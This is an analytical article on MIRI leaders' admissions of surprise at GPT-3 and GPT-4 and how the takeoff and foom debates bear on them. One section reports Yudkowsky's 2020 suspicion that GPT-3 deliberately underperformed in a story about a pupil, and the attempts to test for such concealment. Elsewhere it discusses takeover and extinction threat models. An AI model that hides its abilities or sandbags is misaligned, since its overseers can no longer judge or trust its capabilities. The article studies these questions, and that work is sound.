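# What MIRI's leaders admitted about GPT-3 and GPT-4, and how the admissions were read

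## MIRI, the GPT models and what was expected before 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) far smarter than people. Between 2020 and 2023, several of its senior people said publicly that language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, had gone further than they expected. People who follow the field have argued ever since about whether these admissions are ordinary corrections about dates and methods or weaken the case for expecting catastrophe at all. Much of this dispute depends on what MIRI's researchers believed before the models appeared, and their earlier writings are less clear on that than either side tends to assume.

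Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky decided that giving such a machine human values was a serious unsolved problem, and the institute turned to what the field now calls alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. It took its present name in 2013, and it now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment.

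During the years of the admissions, Yudkowsky was a Senior Research Fellow and sat on the board. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, ran the institute as Executive Director from May 2015 (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*) until 2023, when Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Soares became President and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. MIRI's *Our Team* credits Soares with most of its technical agenda on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoning systems. Rob Bensinger worked in communications. The leaders did not agree about everything, so an admission by one does not commit the others. When MIRI announced the 2023 changes, it added that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon favoured different technical research and that the board gave each of them a separate budget for it.

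### Next-word prediction and scaling

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models from OpenAI. Each is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave the true next token the probability p, its penalty, or loss, is −log p, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty.

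The learning itself happens by *gradient descent*. For each weight w, the training program works out how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, then moves w a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After enough repetitions, the network predicts text well. No programmer wrote the rules it uses, and working them out from the weights is very hard.

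*Scaling*, which researchers also call "stacking more layers", means making a network more capable by adding parameters, data and computing power while changing the design very little. By early 2020 OpenAI's researchers had found that the loss L, an average penalty for prediction errors, falls along a smooth curve as computing power C grows, roughly L ∝ C^(−α) for some small constant α. Each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the loss by about the same proportion. But nobody could use the curve to tell when a network would learn a particular skill, such as multiplication.

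OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. When a user typed a few worked examples of a task, GPT-3 could often complete a new one correctly. It did arithmetic, translated and unscrambled anagrams this way, without separate training for each task. GPT-3 surprised others besides MIRI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called this learning-to-learn a different kind of gain from GPT-2's, and admitted having suspected that the benefits of size would be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters.

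Gwern also suggested why such a crude training task might produce real skill. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so early in training it memorises. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so past some point the most efficient way to predict text about arithmetic is to do the arithmetic. This is a conjecture about what happens inside the network, and anyone who thought of next-word prediction as sophisticated parroting would not have expected the network to learn arithmetic this way.

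OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It reported that the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 could also take images as input, and in a launch demonstration it turned a photo of a hand-drawn sketch into code for a working web page.

### Takeoff and the core of general intelligence

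MIRI always worried less about programs at this level than about *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a gradual one lasts years. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff in which an AI improves itself repeatedly, each improvement making it better at finding the next.

Yudkowsky gave a toy version of this feedback in "True Sources of Disagreement", an essay of December 2008. Let y stand for the logarithm of computing power. Human engineers who work at a constant speed raise y at a steady rate, which is the familiar Moore's law. Now suppose that the engineers are themselves minds running on the computers they design. Their speed grows with e^y, so

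dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t),

and y shoots towards infinity as the time t approaches a fixed date C. Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity; he took the equation to hold only for as long as Moore's law would otherwise have lasted. The model also leaves out anything that faster thinking cannot hurry, such as building a factory. It shows how a feedback loop could turn steady progress into an explosion, and leaves open whether real AI research contains a loop that tight.

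The hypothesis of a *core of general intelligence* is that general thinking depends on a few key mechanisms, and that a jump in ability might start when a system acquires them. A system without them could excel at narrow tasks and still be unable to do science, but once it had them, its ability would rise sharply in every field at once. The main evidence is our own species. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees working together can't do the work of one engineer, and Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms rather than size.

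In a 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that he had once found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling but had cooled on it after looking at the details. He argued that part of the human leap came from the sudden start of cultural learning, which AI training will not repeat, and that people will fill in for whatever an AI cannot yet do, which should smooth out AI progress. Yudkowsky replied that a complicated history usually contains thresholds somewhere. He said that anyone who expects none in AI's history, because the human threshold was peculiar to humans, is mistaking ignorance of that history for simplicity in it. This is a fair objection to confident predictions of smooth progress, but it does not establish where the AI threshold lies or whether GPT-3 was below it.

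### Three beliefs about neural networks

Arguments about MIRI's record often confuse three beliefs. The first is that neural networks cannot produce general intelligence at any size. The second is that they can, but not soon, because computers are not powerful enough or some necessary idea is missing. The third is that neural networks would be unsafe if they did become generally intelligent, because nobody can check what goals a trained network has.

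GPT-3 is strong evidence against the "not soon" claim and weaker evidence against "cannot", since a network that can unscramble anagrams might still stop improving well before it could do a scientist's work. Its skill at anagrams is very little evidence about "unsafe". So it matters a good deal which of these claims MIRI's people held, and when.

The text that critics quote most is Yudkowsky's "Logical or Connectionist AI?", published on 17 November 2008 according to MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*. ("Connectionist" is an older word for work on neural networks.) Yudkowsky remarked in it that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, but in the next sentence he declined to draw any conclusion from that. Out of context, the remark sounds like a claim that networks could not produce it. The essay criticized the way enthusiasts had marketed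 networks as a revolt against cold logic, when in his view a network was just a system with numbers that were adjusted to reduce its error. His one flat prediction of failure was about old-fashioned logical AI, which he did not expect to reach general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

The essay is poor evidence that Yudkowsky thought neural networks could never work. It is somewhat better evidence that he expected little from them in the near future, since it gives readers no reason to think they were the leading candidate. His defenders have since said that his real objection was always the opacity of networks, but the essay fits poorly with that claim. He called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program, because the network's work happened on the chip, where he could look at it, while the logic program relied on names its human operators had typed in.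 The networks he was describing usually had three layers, and his complaint about "giant, inscrutable matrices" comes from a 2023 talk.

### The debate with Hanson

Five days before that essay appeared, the economist Robin Hanson had opened a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky on whether AI would go foom. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts with later material. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private until it can take over the world. The nearest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed off the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had grasped early that computer tools could help build better computer tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small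 insights from a large community, and that one group can achieve little with a few key ideas.

His view of AI was similar. He believed that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew too little, so he thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. He later credited most of the recent successes to cheaper hardware and to people patiently combining many small contributions.

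Yudkowsky expected progress in AI to come mostly from a small number of deep insights. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that scores Hanson somewhat ahead, collects Yudkowsky's statements with page numbers. He put foom on a timescale of "weeks or hours". He expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he did not rule out a large agency that used huge amounts of hardware from the start. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on one from 1996.

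A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3. This does not directly contradict Yudkowsky's figure, because running a finished mind takes far less computing than training one. He was also estimating what a well-designed mind would need, not what the first clumsy one would use. Still, someone who shared his view in 2008 would have watched for a clever new design, while GPT-3 was an old design made much larger.

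Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described a plain network that would learn arithmetic and translation from training on internet text. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that Hanson's view left no room for deep learning (the training of many-layered networks), because it called for custom engineering for each skill.

The debate gives critics less evidence against Yudkowsky on timing than they might hope for, because his stated position was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either." He did commit himself to the view that insight matters much more than hardware in building AI. Of everything he wrote before 2020, that view is the hardest to reconcile with GPT-3.

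### AlphaGo and the search for other foundations

Yudkowsky's view had shifted by 2016. On 27 January 2016, DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none. The search methods that work for chess had long worked poorly for Go, which human masters play largely by intuition. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and propose moves. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook the same day that he had already privately named a neural Go program far above the trend as a warning sign. He did not say that deep learning itself would be the method that reached general intelligence. He concluded that human intelligence might be less complicated than people supposed, and that current programs might be touching its foundations. He thought the next sign to watch for might be a similar jump in computer programming.

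Later in 2016 he wrote that it was amazing that neural networks worked at all, and terrifying that sheer computing power could make such training methods succeed. So he already accepted that neural networks could work, and he first expressed surprise at them publicly four years before GPT-3.

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), a post whose ideas the institute credited to Soares, senior staff said they now thought shorter timelines more likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human thinking. One reason they gave was AlphaGo, because existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up to Go. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI still needed to match human performance elsewhere. It also put more weight on the possibility that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the day. The shift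 was modest, and the staff's combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035.

The same post announced new research that MIRI would keep private. In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018) explained the purpose of that research in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. (Several colleagues helped write the update, and Soares signed it to show that he endorsed it.) One theme was to find new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely useful as gradient descent but whose workings people could follow from the beginning. It later gave up the programme.

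Soares wrote that MIRI chose to look elsewhere because he feared gradient descent would succeed, not because he expected it to fail. He argued that humanity could reach AGI by trial and error without understanding intelligence, since evolution had done so with no understanding. He feared that gradient descent would succeed in the same blind way and produce a machine with goals its makers had never chosen. In his view, a system built on the principles of the day would be "too opaque to align in practice", however much anyone improved its reliability. He said that MIRI was not trying to beat ordinary machine learning at its own tasks, and that its methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He also allowed that deep learning might already be on the brink of AGI, in which case most of the programme's value would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning.

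By 2018, MIRI's published position was that advanced AI built with existing machine learning methods would be unsafe. It also held, tentatively, that these methods would not produce advanced AI soon, but it did not claim that they never could. By starting a research programme to replace the foundations of machine learning, MIRI was betting that it had enough time. The work would be slow, and would help only if it was finished before existing methods produced advanced AI. Soares admitted that his colleagues disagreed about how long they had.

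None of these documents contains a forecast of what a language model would be able to do by 2020. In the 2021 chat, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, from around 2008 to 2015, which abilities AI would show before AGI, and Yudkowsky could think of no such predictions. They left it that his model of the future was supposed to produce them only rarely. GPT-3 therefore contradicted no prediction of his on that subject, and how much it surprised him can be judged only from what he said about it afterwards.

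## What MIRI researchers said about GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that people could be looking at the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it was, though he did not want to sound an alarm too early. The evidence came from AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3. A player, Arthur Breitman, had used the game to write a lesson in which a teacher tried to show a pupil called John how to tell balanced parentheses, such as "( )", from unbalanced ones, such as "(". John never learned, and one reader counted 18 correct answers out of 32, close to what guessing would give.

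Yudkowsky found this odd, because in other settings GPT-3 seemed able to write code and multiply five-digit numbers. Perhaps it could not recognise the pattern. Or perhaps it could but wrote wrong answers anyway, because its training had rewarded it for predicting how a text continues, and a story about a struggling pupil usually continues with the pupil struggling. Nobody could find out which explanation was right, and that frightened Yudkowsky most.

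He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it had any way to tell definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" held back in that run, and he said he expected the money to go unclaimed. Showing that GPT-3 also failed under many other prompts would not be enough. He urged the company to store the inputs and random seeds of every run, so that it could reproduce the interesting ones, and to get better at seeing what happened inside its models.

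Users of LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, tried to answer the question from outside. One spent hours in AI Dungeon asking mathematicians, calculators and simulated computers about parentheses, got mostly nonsense, and concluded that the game was a convincing form of autocomplete. Another changed the prompt and got four right answers out of four. A third pointed out that GPT-3 reports probabilities, so anyone with access could compare

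P(correct answer | the pupil is clever) with P(correct answer | the pupil is slow).

A large gap would show that GPT-3's performance depended on the character it was writing, but not whether GPT-3 had worked out the right answer in John's case and then suppressed it, which was what Yudkowsky wanted to know.

Several commenters objected to the word "deliberately". They argued that a text predictor that writes a slow pupil's wrong answers is doing what it was trained to do, and would be pretending only if it chose a less likely continuation to serve some other purpose. I think they were right about the word, but their objection doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint about transparency. LessWrong's list of open bounties, *Bounties & Prizes (active)*, by Bird Concept and plex (2020), still included the offer five years later. Apparently nobody ever claimed it, though the list may be out of date.

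The thread is only loosely an admission. Yudkowsky took seriously the idea that GPT-3 understood more than it showed, rather than dismissing it as a parrot, but he did not write that it had beaten his expectations.

The MIRI researcher Abram Demski had asked a similar question a little earlier, on 8 July, in a forum post, abramdemski (2020), *How "honest" is GPT-3?*. It discussed a conversation in which GPT-3 told Gwern some very bad cat puns and then explained them just as badly. Demski saw several possibilities. GPT-3 might be bad at making puns and separately bad at explaining them. It might be using the same poor understanding of puns to make and explain them, in which case its explanations were honest. Or it might understand puns well and be imitating a person who explains them badly. He guessed that the two failures were separate, but added that GPT-3 was "pretty impressive" and that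 he might be wrong.

He also proposed training GPT-3 further on puns until it made better ones, then checking whether its explanations improved too. If they did, both skills probably relied on the same knowledge. Demski noted that this would not prove honesty, because a system that used its knowledge to produce pleasing answers would improve in the same way. Gwern replied with a simpler test, asking GPT-3 to explain real puns by other people, and it failed "abysmally". He attributed the failure to GPT-3 receiving text in chunks of several letters, which obscure how words sound.

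### The December 2020 update

In a December 2020 update to supporters, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as writing that its main research, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the work, and others were moving to different experiments.

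Part of the reason, Soares wrote, was that the work was moving too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be" and given how hard he thought alignment was. He argued that alignment research has a deadline, so it is better to drop a project that is too slow and look for one that could still finish in time.

MIRI did not mention GPT-3 or language models anywhere in the update, and it gave no new estimate of when AGI would arrive. Its disappointment also predated GPT-3. In December 2019, it had reported "steady progress" on the programme but poor concrete results. GPT-3 may well have influenced Soares's sense of how much time was left, but he didn't say so, and reading the update as an admission about GPT-3 is an inference.

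A stronger version of the same reading appeared about a year later in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an early 2022 essay that argues against worrying too much about larger GPT models. It claims, without giving a source, that MIRI had been "pretty public" about a shift towards transformer alignment because of OpenAI's work. (The transformer is the network design behind the GPT models.) MIRI wrote nearly the opposite in its 2020 update, saying that its next directions were unlikely to resemble the ones popular elsewhere and that its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

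The claim does have some basis. The essay mentions a MIRI project on "visible thoughts" as one possible way to get a language model to show how confident it is. MIRI also employed Evan Hubinger, who said his biggest project of 2020 was probably an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. All eleven were "prosaic", meaning that they assume AI built with methods much like today's. So some people at MIRI were working on existing kinds of AI, but this was not a public change of direction by the institute, and Hubinger's interest in these proposals is not evidence that GPT-3 caused one.

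### Soares's 85%

In a 2021 response to a report on AI risk by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. The published transcript of a group chat that Yudkowsky held that September opens with an excerpt from this response.

Soares argued that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, people had explained why AGI was far off by listing things AI could not do, such as basic image recognition, Go, StarCraft, helping programmers, and Winograd schemas (sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to). AI had since learned to do nearly all of them. The remaining items were mostly what he called intangibles, such as programming that is "actually good", and he thought AI that could do these well would be very close to AGI.

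He compared this with the time just before other inventions. When a technology is very far off, experts can point to specific technical hurdles, and he thought AI had left that stage a few years earlier. He knew of no project on the brink of AGI but would not be very shocked to learn of one. He thought a project might reach that point in twenty years or in two, and that he would have no right to feel indignant if it was two.

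His last reason comes closest to an admission. He had tried adjusting his beliefs until AI progress surprised him by being fast about as often as by being slow, and he "ended up expecting a bunch of rapid progress". He did not say whether earlier progress had mostly been faster or slower than he expected, but the adjustment makes sense only if it had mostly been faster.

The rule behind this comes from probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by 2070 and E the event that next year's progress is faster than expected. Then

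P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E).

A person's belief today has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is. If their estimate keeps moving in one direction, they could have made some of that change in advance. Counting surprises is a rough way to apply this rule, because it ignores their size. A person with sound beliefs could have many small surprises in one direction and a rare large one in the other.

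The 85% figure alone does not show that Soares's timeline had shortened. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, 85% over 49 years would mean a little under 4% a year, and about a 58% chance that AGI would still not exist by 2035. In 2017, MIRI's staff had collectively given that outcome a medium-to-high probability. Soares did not say that the yearly chance was constant, and he may have expected AGI much sooner than this calculation implies. His remark about balancing surprises is better evidence that his timeline had shortened, but it doesn't mention GPT-3 either.

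### "Very unpleasantly surprising"

In the group chat in early September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote under his own name and most of the other participants were anonymous. One of them asked, "How likely really is hard takeoff?", meaning a fast one. The questioner thought that GPT and similar systems were clearly touching the edges of AGI, but doubted that anyone could easily turn this into very quick self-improvement.

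Yudkowsky referred to his old debate with Robin Hanson and said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. He had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" that such simple designs could produce "generalizing systems", and that more computing power improved them so quickly. He did not give a probability.

He could now imagine people scaling a system to human level and somewhat above it without repeated self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had once thought necessary. Ability might therefore rise quickly well before any foom began. He now found it more plausible that the world could spend a while with AGI that was not yet superintelligent, though he added that it wasn't clear this would help.

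Yudkowsky had expected building AI to be mostly about algorithms, and he now admitted that simple designs plus a lot of computing power went further than he had thought. He did not name GPT-3, though the questioner had just mentioned GPT. His phrase "generalizing systems" probably also included DeepMind's game-playing programs.

Yudkowsky's verdict on the debate is more doubtful. Simple networks that learn for themselves fit his view better than Hanson's hopes for facts typed in by hand, but the importance of computing power fits his view less well. A single scale running between the two men's views hides this, since a person can be right about how simple the design would be and wrong about how much hardware it would need.

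Yudkowsky also kept most of his belief in foom. Another participant doubted that an AGI well past human intelligence would improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky answered that an AGI well past humans in all respects obviously would tend to, and that he suspected he would do it himself if he could copy and edit his own mind. He allowed one kind of exception, an AGI that was brilliant at designing proteins and tiny machines, poor at manipulating people, and content to leave its own design alone. So the pause he now found plausible was for AI around human level or AI with very uneven abilities.

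Later in the chat, someone said that GPT would not kill everyone if its makers scaled it up further. Yudkowsky replied that DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero improved with more computing power, and he thought the company's protein-folding program, AlphaFold 2, did too. He wrote that GPT-3 "doesn't scale" and that he therefore expected AGI to look more like MuZero, which had learned to play board games and Atari games without being told the rules.

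Taken literally, this contradicts what he had said earlier the same day about systems that scale fast, and it is hard to reconcile with the smooth curves OpenAI had measured for language models. He probably meant computing power used while a system is running. MuZero searches through possible moves, so it can play better with more time to search, while GPT-3 does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. Later in 2021, Ngo told Yudkowsky that it was pretty difficult to apply more computing power to a trained network while it was running. Yudkowsky replied that people were likely to improve on designs with this weakness, plausibly before anyone reached general intelligence.

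If that is what he meant, he was treating GPT-3's limits as a fault in one design, not a limit on neural networks. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* also attributes to him a private remark that fits this reading, that some later GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to AI dangerous enough to threaten human existence. The remark is second-hand, and its meaning depends heavily on what the other things are.

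### The mistake as Yudkowsky described it

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the same subject on 14 September 2021. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind because of arguments by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky said he could not remember doing so, but that AlphaZero and "the entire deep learning revolution" had changed his mind a lot.

He then described his error. In 2008 he had wanted to answer Hanson's reasons for thinking that AI would not improve quickly, and he concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer. He missed the possibility that Hanson's reasons could fail earlier and "in a more boring way", when someone ran a fairly ordinary program on thousands of chips and got real progress. He also blamed his response to the many readers who had agreed with Hanson. He had put his effort into persuading them and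 too little into asking whether progress might be faster than he himself expected.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this mattered. Yudkowsky thought the argument about self-improvement had been correct about its own subject, but a different subject had turned out to matter first. Ngo answered that the argument had a hidden premise, that nothing else would come along and make self-improvement much less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was simply wrong. He said that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AGI.

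Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He agreed that the premise was there and said he had since learned to state such things out loud. He also said that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways. But he denied that GPT-like progress had refuted the original argument. He said the argument had always been about how an AGI could go much further once it was good enough, not about how AI would reach human-level generality. He maintained that a sufficiently smart AGI would still foom if people lost control of it.

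This seems slightly at odds with the group chat, where he had listed self-improvement among the tricks he once thought necessary for reaching "human+" levels. The two statements are consistent if "human+" means clearly above human. If it includes human level, he had conceded more in the chat than he would to Ngo a few days later. It isn't clear from either transcript which he meant.

I find Ngo's point about the premise persuasive. GPT-3 weakens the argument that self-improvement will be the first important route to very capable AI, which readers could easily have taken away from the 2008 debate. It doesn't affect the argument that self-improvement *can* produce a sudden leap.

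### A shallow kind of generality

Later on 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds". The commentary opens their published exchange. He granted that GPT-3 and MuZero were general, but called it a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He wrote that neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, though MuZero beat chimpanzees at many Atari games and GPT-3 beat them at any number of problems posed as text.

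He explained that gradient descent can memorise shallow patterns much faster than evolution can write genes, and from far more data than an animal ever encounters. A network can therefore cover many subjects while staying stupid in each of them. He called this an alternative route into some kinds of thinking. He did not think it meant that there were no deep mechanisms behind human thought, or that AI developers would fail to find them.

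Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI should come before an extremely powerful one and should already have a large effect on the world. Yudkowsky replied that earlier systems of some kind always exist, and that this tells us little. He said that an hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was nearly critical but produced hardly any power. People might one day look back and decide that GPT-3 had been "totally presaging stuff all over the place", he said, but it was still not transforming society because it had not crossed the threshold at which AI would do so.

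This let Yudkowsky admit surprise at GPT-3 while keeping his idea that general intelligence has a core, since he could classify everything GPT-3 did as shallow. Whether that was fair depends on how the network worked internally. If Gwern was right that a large enough network really learns to add, then training on text produces some real procedures along with memorised patterns, which makes it harder to separate shallow from deep. Yudkowsky didn't give others a way to measure depth so that they could make the distinction themselves.

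### GPT-3 and science

In their later talk, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on how strongly GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky said they were "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he thought was close to Christiano's. He gave credit to Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to be the person who had made something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky could not recall making one himself. Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language in the summer of 2018, but did not know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had got by then.

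Yudkowsky's concession had a limit. GPT-3 did not convince him that scaling the same design to 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and training it on 10^13 samples would produce a system equal to a human. He took the figures from a style of forecast that estimates what AGI would need by analogy with the brain. At the 10^16 operations per step he mentioned, the training run would take 10^29 operations, roughly 300,000 times what GPT-3 took. Because he was doubting such a large extrapolation, little can be inferred about what he expected from the next model or two.

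He also said that he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI other than by stacking more layers, but would not share them. He reasoned that if a theory of how to build AGI is true, telling people about it does the world a disservice, and if it is false, an argument based on it is unsound. I can see why someone with his fears would say this, but it means that nobody else could check one of his main reasons for doubting that scaling would be enough.

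Most of the conversation was about science. Ngo thought that GPT-3, with the right prompt, could say interesting and not entirely nonsensical things about advanced science, which a "village idiot" would find very hard. Yudkowsky was not sure GPT-3 would do better even at that. Ngo then suggested comparing GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence, and Yudkowsky thought this person was far above GPT-3. Ngo asked what such a person could clearly do that GPT-3 could not, and Yudkowsky's first answer was "make sense" at all.

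He thought science was much more than arranging scientific sentences into plausible paragraphs. Universities already employed many people who did that with more sophistication than GPT-3, he argued, and little progress came of it. He called GPT-3 "legitimately more well-read at its lower level of intelligence", with breadth but without the depth of a person at the 10th percentile.

Ngo proposed a test in which people would study an economics textbook for a month, and then they and GPT-3 would be asked what inflation is and what happens to prices when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, so in a fair match people would read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing their own until they sounded right. He predicted that many people at the 10th percentile, if paid well enough, could learn to multiply six-digit numbers and so beat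 GPT-3 at that. They never settled on an experiment. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky trusted peer review so little that even well-reviewed papers by a narrow AI would not count as evidence against his view, which made it hard to find a result they would predict differently.

Yudkowsky was right that the two kinds of training differ. But Ngo had asked whether GPT-3 gave better answers, which does not depend on how it learned. By insisting on matched training, Yudkowsky replaced a test of what GPT-3 could do with a test of how efficiently it had learned, on which humans were bound to do well.

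Later in the same talk, he said GPT-3 had provided "some amount of real evidence about AI capabilities advancing faster than I expected", and some evidence that its task needed shallower thinking than he had expected. He compared this with Go, which many people had thought would require much deeper thought than chess. He said AlphaGo probably did think more deeply than the chess program Deep Blue, but by less than those people had supposed. Self-driving cars were an example of the opposite, he said, because shallow methods had not been enough for the last 0.1% of driving conditions.

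A skill can arrive early because AI is advancing faster than expected or because the task was easier than it looked. Only the first explanation implies that harder skills should come sooner too. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 was evidence for both but did not say in what proportion, so his statement does not show how far his expectations for science or engineering had moved. He still thought it unlikely that shallow thinking could invent nanotechnology before AI learned to think deeply, though he called a shallow system that wrote correct scientific papers "an imaginable surprise".

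### A guess about translation

Yudkowsky gave GPT-3 more credit in a written exchange with Christiano in late 2021. Christiano had said he did not feel GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality", and that he expected such systems to improve smoothly to human level. Yudkowsky asked him what abilities this implied over the next five years, then offered his own guess.

He reasoned that GPT-3 wrote so well that it must contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English faithfully and as a native speaker would, but that nobody had found the right way to train it to do so. Once someone did, he thought, about 170 billion parameters would probably be enough, the design might need no important changes, and people would realize in retrospect that they could have had such a translator in 2020. He did not predict when this would happen, and said the missing trick might take twenty years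 to find.

Yudkowsky ranked GPT-3 below a chimpanzee in depth, but he also believed it had understood two languages well enough to translate like a native speaker. He could hold both views because he did not think translation needed the kind of depth that science needs. The guess about translation shows that by late 2021 he expected much more from networks of this size than they had yet delivered. It was of little use as a test between him and Christiano, who replied that he wouldn't be surprised if a network the size of GPT-3 translated relatively well. Christiano asked for examples of poor translations that Yudkowsky expected to see improved.

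## What Yudkowsky said about GPT-4 in 2023

Yudkowsky made his best-known admissions in three long podcast interviews in early 2023. Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, released its interview in February, some weeks before GPT-4 came out. Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel, who interview scientists and technologists on their podcasts, spoke to him in the second half of March, within about two weeks of GPT-4's release. He was therefore giving them his first reaction to a system whose size and design OpenAI kept secret.

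### Bankless, before GPT-4

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the hosts of Bankless, planned to begin their interview with Yudkowsky by discussing ChatGPT and end with what AI might do to cryptocurrency. They dropped the ending after he told them he expected AI to kill everyone. *Full Transcript*, a lightly edited text of the interview and a later question session, contains one plain admission of surprise. Yudkowsky said he had not foreseen ChatGPT or Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. He also had not expected AIs to be "smoking humans in rap battles before the end of the world", and he added that these AIs were clearly much dumber than people.

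The remark about rap battles suggests that the order of events surprised him. He had not pictured a long period in which AI could improvise rhymed insults better than most people but was still too weak to threaten anyone. He said this more clearly to Patel a month later. He almost certainly did not mean that ChatGPT's underlying technology was new to him, since he had been writing about GPT-3 since 2020 and had earlier in the interview called GPT-3 the big leap forward and ChatGPT a commercial version of it.

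Yudkowsky made the admission while arguing for a fast takeoff. Adams had asked whether superintelligent AI would arrive so quickly that nobody would see the disaster coming. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people, using Go as his model. Programs became competitive with professionals, beat the world champion about a year later, and roughly a year after that were succeeded by one that taught itself from scratch in days. Citing Gwern from memory, he said this last program was at about human level for some thirty minutes. He then allowed that "weird things" could happen before the end, giving ChatGPT as an example, but he treated this as an exception and kept the rest of his old picture of the future.

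When Adams asked how much people should worry about ChatGPT itself, Yudkowsky answered "Zero." He said it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong, "or really right either". Users kept finding prompts that brought out more ability (one earlier model had sounded smarter when told it was Eliezer Yudkowsky), but each discovery produced only a small gain, and taking over the world would require a very large one. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to predict what a human would say next. Training had rewarded it for predicting this correctly, so if an ability would have helped and ChatGPT didn't use it, he thought it probably didn't have that ability.

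This partly answers his July 2020 question about the pupil and the parentheses. A wrong answer that suits the story is little evidence of what a network could do. But if the network gets the story itself wrong, it has failed at the task it was trained for, and concealment is a much less natural explanation.

He also now rated the GPT models as more general than he had before. In September 2021 he had written that GPT-3 was not as deeply general as a chimpanzee. On Bankless, a month before GPT-4 came out, he said it was "genuinely ambiguous" whether ChatGPT was more or less general than one. He may have been using a somewhat different measure, because in 2021 he had stressed depth, while on Bankless he explained generality as the range of things a system can do and how much retraining it needs to do a new one. ChatGPT was also a better model than the GPT-3 of 2020. But he had still moved the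 GPT models from below the chimpanzee to about level with it, on a scale he had chosen himself.

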